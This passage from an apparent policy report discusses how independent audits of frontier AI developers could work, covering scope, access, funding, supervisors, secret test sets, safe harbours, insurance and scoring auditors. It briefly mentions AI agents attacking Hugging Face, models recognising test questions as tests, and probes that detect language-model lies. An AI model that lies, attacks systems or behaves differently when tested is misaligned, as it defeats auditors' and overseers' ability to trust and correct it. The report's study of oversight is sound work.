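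Secrecy is another obstacle, because the information that would reassure an auditor is often what the company most wants to protect. Cryptography can in principle prove a fact about a model without revealing the model, but current methods need too much computing power to be practical at this scale. Anthropic and the UK's AISI have tried a system that hides the model from the tester and the test from the developer, but only with small models outside commercial use.

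Customers who see "AAL-3" in an advertisement could easily mistake it for a safety rating, just as Edelman thought that people misread privacy seals on websites. The grade measures confidence in the audit's conclusions, so an AAL-3 audit might show with little doubt that a company's safeguards are poor.

### Whole companies, and conclusions that expire

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI had not released, so an auditor who examined only the company's products would have missed that model. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about a company from correct findings about one part of it. She might test the flagship model while a riskier one runs internally, or test a model before engineers give it new tools. She might approve components that are safe separately but dangerous together. She might also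 find that the public product is well secured without learning that thieves could copy the model from a poorly guarded server.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want a lead auditor to examine the models and systems, the computing hardware, and the way the company makes decisions. The evidence for this approach comes mostly from cases like Hugging Face. Auditors have little practice at this kind of examination, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. An auditor who cannot observe how people behave on a night shift may fall back on organisation charts and signed policies, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier already collects.

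They also want each conclusion to come with a list of the conditions it depends on, such as the version of the model, its safeguards and the tools it can use, and to lapse when any of them changes. Suppose a developer updates a model weekly and each update has a 5% chance of invalidating the audit. After 13 weeks, the chance that the conclusions still hold is 0.95¹³, or about 51%.

But this works only if somebody notices the change. If an audit of Anthropic had depended on its test machines being offline, it would have remained in force for months after they were connected to the internet. There is also no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new review. If the developer decides, it can call most updates minor, and an inaccurate audit could stay in force for a long time.

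### How much access is enough?

The four levels are based on the assumption that an auditor who sees more will reach sounder conclusions. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this on three tasks in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job, and varied how much of the target model the probe could see, how much data it had and how large the probe was.

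In the first task, the probe estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. With a reasonably large probe, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is to be expected, since that difference depends only on the model's outputs. New York's bias auditors would probably gain more from complete data on applicants than from access to the software's internals.

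In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. With access only to the model's yes-or-no predictions, the probe scored about 0.5 however many queries it made. Adding access to the number behind each prediction raised the score by 0.08 on average. It rose by another 0.06 with the internal layer nearest the output, hardly at all with the middle layer, and by 0.05 with the layer nearest the input.

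The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no view of the internals, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Further layers added very little. However, a probe with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie it was trained on and only 0.67 on other kinds. In some cases, extra access or data made the probe worse at recognising unfamiliar lies.

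The first two tasks used tiny models, and the third used benchmark transcripts. The researchers also knew the right answers, which a real auditor does not, and their charts show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which overstates the probe's performance. A better method, though, might achieve more with the same access. The study supports deciding how much access auditors need for each task. A developer that refuses to reveal a model's internals could offer a bias auditor more queries instead, but more queries would not help an auditor who suspects the developer of faking answers. If a rule required only "internal access", a developer might comply by providing a layer that gives the auditor no new information.

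Goyal and colleagues point out that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not query the main model involved. The investigators could read what its agents had done, but could not test whether it would do the same under different circumstances.

### Who pays, and who chooses

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund. An independent non-profit would run the fund, select and pay the assessors, and rotate them between companies. A company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which was roughly $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies at the time. By Brundage and colleagues' very rough price estimates, $10 million would buy about ten AAL-2 audits.

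Some proposals aim to stop developers from shopping for lenient auditors. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, where auditors reported far more truthfully under a package that included random assignment and central payment. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular scheme for AI because evidence is so scarce, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Other industries commonly treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. That rule would be hard to apply to AI auditing, since a specialist firm with five equally large clients gets 20% of its fees from each.

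Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. Brundage and colleagues put the specialist workforce at perhaps a few hundred people. A simple lottery might send a biologist to examine hacking, so a fund would have to draw names within each speciality, and some lists would be very short. Deciding who goes on the lists would be contentious too. According to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

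Changing how auditors are paid also leaves open who controls their reports. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites unnamed sources who said that, as recently as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over the full text. If a fund assigned Anthropic an auditor it had not worked with before, the auditor would no longer depend on Anthropic for payment, but under that policy Anthropic could still require approval of the report.

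### An auditor of auditors

After the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, which could set standards, accredit auditors, have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and withdraw accreditation from auditors who do poor work. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would establish licensed "Independent Verification Organizations" to assess developers. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports this idea.

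Such a supervisor would have been useful in New York, where the Comptroller re-examined published bias audits and found potential problems that the city had missed. The PCAOB's record shows that inspections are valuable but hard to interpret. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), a Columbia Law School site, inspectors found that the four largest accounting firms lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 26% of the audits examined in the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The post puts the odds that the last drop was random at 1 in 14,000.

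The fall could be due to better auditing or to more lenient inspectors. The Securities and Exchange Commission had replaced all but one member of the board of the PCAOB, which it oversees. The post suggests that the board removed some findings, but presents this as speculation because the law keeps the process secret. There were other signs of weaker oversight. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that financial penalties halved in 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025) describes pay and budget cuts for the following year.

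The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the opposite complaint, that the PCAOB's budget grew by 40% in a few years and that its power to charge fees to more than 8,400 companies gives it almost unlimited money without meaningful oversight. An AI supervisor could disappoint both sets of critics, because making it independent of politicians also leaves fewer people able to correct it. Brundage and colleagues suggest varied sources of funding, board members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and a role for several governments. A supervisor could also publish how often its second auditors disagreed with the first, so outsiders could at least see whether it was still repeating any of the first auditors' work.

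### Free choice of tests, and tests nobody has seen

An auditor who only confirms the results of a developer's chosen tests cannot discover what those tests omit. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors set their own measures and criteria, and change the scope when they find something unexpected. The West Virginia team that drove Volkswagens around California is a good precedent. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors register their questions and criteria before testing, which would discourage them from picking whatever result suits them. An auditor who follows up a surprise would then have to label that part exploratory.

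Letting auditors choose their own tests helps little unless they also have enough time to run them. An auditor who can run any test but has only four days will run the quick ones.

Keeping the questions private addresses Goodhart's law more directly. Suppose a model fails 10% of a certain kind of request, and its developer trains it on 60% of the questions in a familiar test without fixing the underlying weakness. If the model now passes all the questions it was trained on, it fails 0.4 × 10%, or 4%, of that test, but still fails 10% of new questions of the same kind. With 500 questions in each set, an auditor should expect about 20 failures on the old set and 50 on the new one, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The comparison is valid only if the two sets are equally hard.

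A question does not stay private for long once it passes through the developer's computers. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. They also suggest adding "canary" data, which can later reveal whether a model was trained on the test. Neither measure helps if the model can recognize an unfamiliar question as a test. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding scoring errors in the questions. An auditor could show the current set to a supervisor and publish old sets after retiring them, but she would need to keep replacing the questions for the test to stay private.

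### Reporting how an evaluation was run

The same model can pass or fail depending on the software tools, memory and budget an evaluator gives it. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares testing a model without these to crash-testing an engine instead of a car. Readers therefore need to know how the evaluator set up the test. Staufer and colleagues have proposed a standard format called "audit cards", which Goyal and colleagues describe as including the level and type of access an auditor had. STREAM, a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological dangers, lists the details a developer should give so that outsiders can judge how rigorous a test was.

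These formats address a real deficiency, since Brundage and colleagues found that some system cards did not even name the outside evaluators. Disclosure also takes little effort, and it lets a reader distinguish "we found nothing in a month" from "we found nothing in an afternoon". But it does not improve the test. SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra, and disclosing that did not give it more time. A developer could also fill in every field with stock phrases such as "appropriate elicitation", and the DNA laboratories' reports suggest that this is a realistic worry. A format that requires numbers, such as hours of work and attempts per question, is harder to fill with stock phrases.

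### Legal protection for outside researchers

Independent researchers find many of the faults in AI systems. Developers' terms of use can prohibit this work, so a researcher who tries to make a model misbehave may lose her account or face legal action. A safe harbour would protect her if she tests in good faith, reports her findings responsibly and does not misuse sensitive information. Developers could commit to most of this protection now, without waiting for a law.

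Brundage and colleagues explain why official access is not a substitute. An auditor testing whether a company notices customers misusing its model must behave like a customer, because special treatment would spoil the test. She may therefore have to break the terms of use. Security researchers have long worked under similar policies for reporting software flaws. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a version for AI, called coordinated flaw disclosure, which includes a process for settling disputed reports. These disputes would be harder to settle than those in software security, since people may not agree that a model's answer is a flaw.

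Auditors want protection too, because a small firm could not survive a lawsuit from a developer whose share price fell after a bad report. If the law protected auditors too broadly, neither they nor the developer would be liable for harm that an audit should have caught. A narrow safe harbour could protect only researchers the developer has approved, who need it least, and would do nothing for employees. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* quotes Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, as saying that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his account.

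### What insurers could and could not do

After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. As Koivula and Tlaie recount, it grew into the first TÜV, one of the inspection bodies that now check German cars. An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to want an honest inspection, unlike a company that only needs a certificate. If insurers charged AI developers with good audits lower premiums, the developers would have a reason to want them too.

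This works best for losses that are frequent enough to price, such as a customer's costs when an AI agent deletes its files. But suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, and its policy pays out at most $500 million. The expected annual loss is $100 million, but the insurer's share is only $500,000. An AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million or more, which is more than the insurer would save even if the audit removed the risk entirely, so the insurer may well settle for a questionnaire.

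Brundage and colleagues accept that insurance suits operational risks better than the fundamentally uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Some insurers have begun to exclude all harm from AI. Governments could require developers that sell to them to have insurance that explicitly covers it, and Koivula and Tlaie want liability laws that make developers responsible for the harm they cause. The amount a company can pay still limits what liability laws can recover.

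### Scoring auditors against what happens next

None of these reforms directly rewards an auditor for being right. One could record each auditor's conclusions and compare them with what the systems later did, as people do with weather forecasters. Finance has a rough equivalent in how often companies have to correct accounts that their auditors had approved, which CLS Blue Sky Blog describes as one of the few objective measures of auditors apart from inspections. The idea is barely developed for AI. Brundage and colleagues would like standards to be revised in light of real outcomes, but they leave to later work the search for quality indicators that are hard to game.

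The worst failures are rare, which makes it hard to tell careful auditors from careless ones by their records. Suppose that 1% of the systems approved by a careful auditor later fail badly, compared with 3% of those approved by a careless one. After 50 audits, the careful auditor has a 61% chance of having no such failures, and the careless one has a 22% chance. A regulator would need about 760 audits from each to have an 80% chance of telling them apart at the usual 5% significance level, which would take 38 years at 20 audits a year.

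Asking auditors for probabilities gives more information, but not enough. A common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability the auditor gave and o is 1 if the failure happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is q, the average score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

When q is 1%, an auditor who always says "no risk" scores on average only 0.0001 worse than one who says 1%. Other formulas penalize this overconfidence heavily when a failure occurs, but that may happen after the auditor has retired.

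A regulator could instead score auditors on more common events, such as flaws that other people find within six months. If such flaws turned up in 20% of the careful auditor's systems and 40% of the careless one's, about 80 audits from each would be enough to tell them apart. This is only useful if auditors who miss ordinary flaws also miss catastrophic ones. Lesser warnings preceded both the Nimrod fire and the Hugging Face attack, which is some reason to think they do, but nobody has tested this for AI auditors.

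The scores would need other corrections. A popular model has more incidents because more people use it. An audit that persuades a developer to fix a fault prevents the incident that would have proved the auditor right. Auditors might also protect their records by avoiding risky clients or predicting disaster for every client. The scores would also depend on somebody recording the incidents. Goyal and colleagues note that the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, partly because the law's definition concerns behaviour outside an evaluation, so scores based on those reports would have missed the best-known AI incident of the year.

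Reopening the audit after each serious failure would be more practical. A supervisor could find out whether the auditor had examined the part that failed, relied on a false assumption, or reported the danger and been ignored. IIHS discovered the small-overlap problem in much this way. A supervisor can learn a good deal about an audit from one failure, but little about how that auditor compares with others.

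### Which harms, and which firms

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an advocacy group, has warned that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives New York's hiring law as an example, because the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change much of what employers do.

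The warnings also apply to frontier audits. Brundage and colleagues include emotional dependence on AI and self-harm among the risks that auditors should examine, but find that the California and New York laws do not cover such harms. Their list deliberately leaves out wider effects such as economic disruption and the gradual loss of human skills. Audits would protect companies, as CDT fears, if a government gave developers broad immunity from lawsuits in return for a shallow audit. Brundage and colleagues also oppose that exchange.

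Large companies could also benefit because they can more easily afford audits. Brundage and colleagues guess that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. If an AAL-2 audit cost $1 million, it would take 0.005% of the revenue of a developer that earns $20 billion, but 10% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. A small company might decide not to launch its product. It would also have to spare engineers to answer the auditor's questions, while a large one could hire people to do this. Large audit firms could gain a similar advantage if only the biggest could afford the accreditation, insurance and secure offices that deep audits require.

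The objection is weaker for frontier models than for hiring software, because training a frontier model already costs far more than an audit. A pooled fund would help, since a start-up that spent $20 million on AI development would pay in only $10,000 at the rate Koivula and Tlaie suggest. Governments could also exempt small firms, as California largely does by revenue. But a small company can build a dangerous model for a narrow purpose such as biology, and a revenue-based exemption could still cover it. Brundage and colleagues suggest setting separate thresholds for particular dangers and having regulators with enough technical knowledge to grant exemptions quickly.
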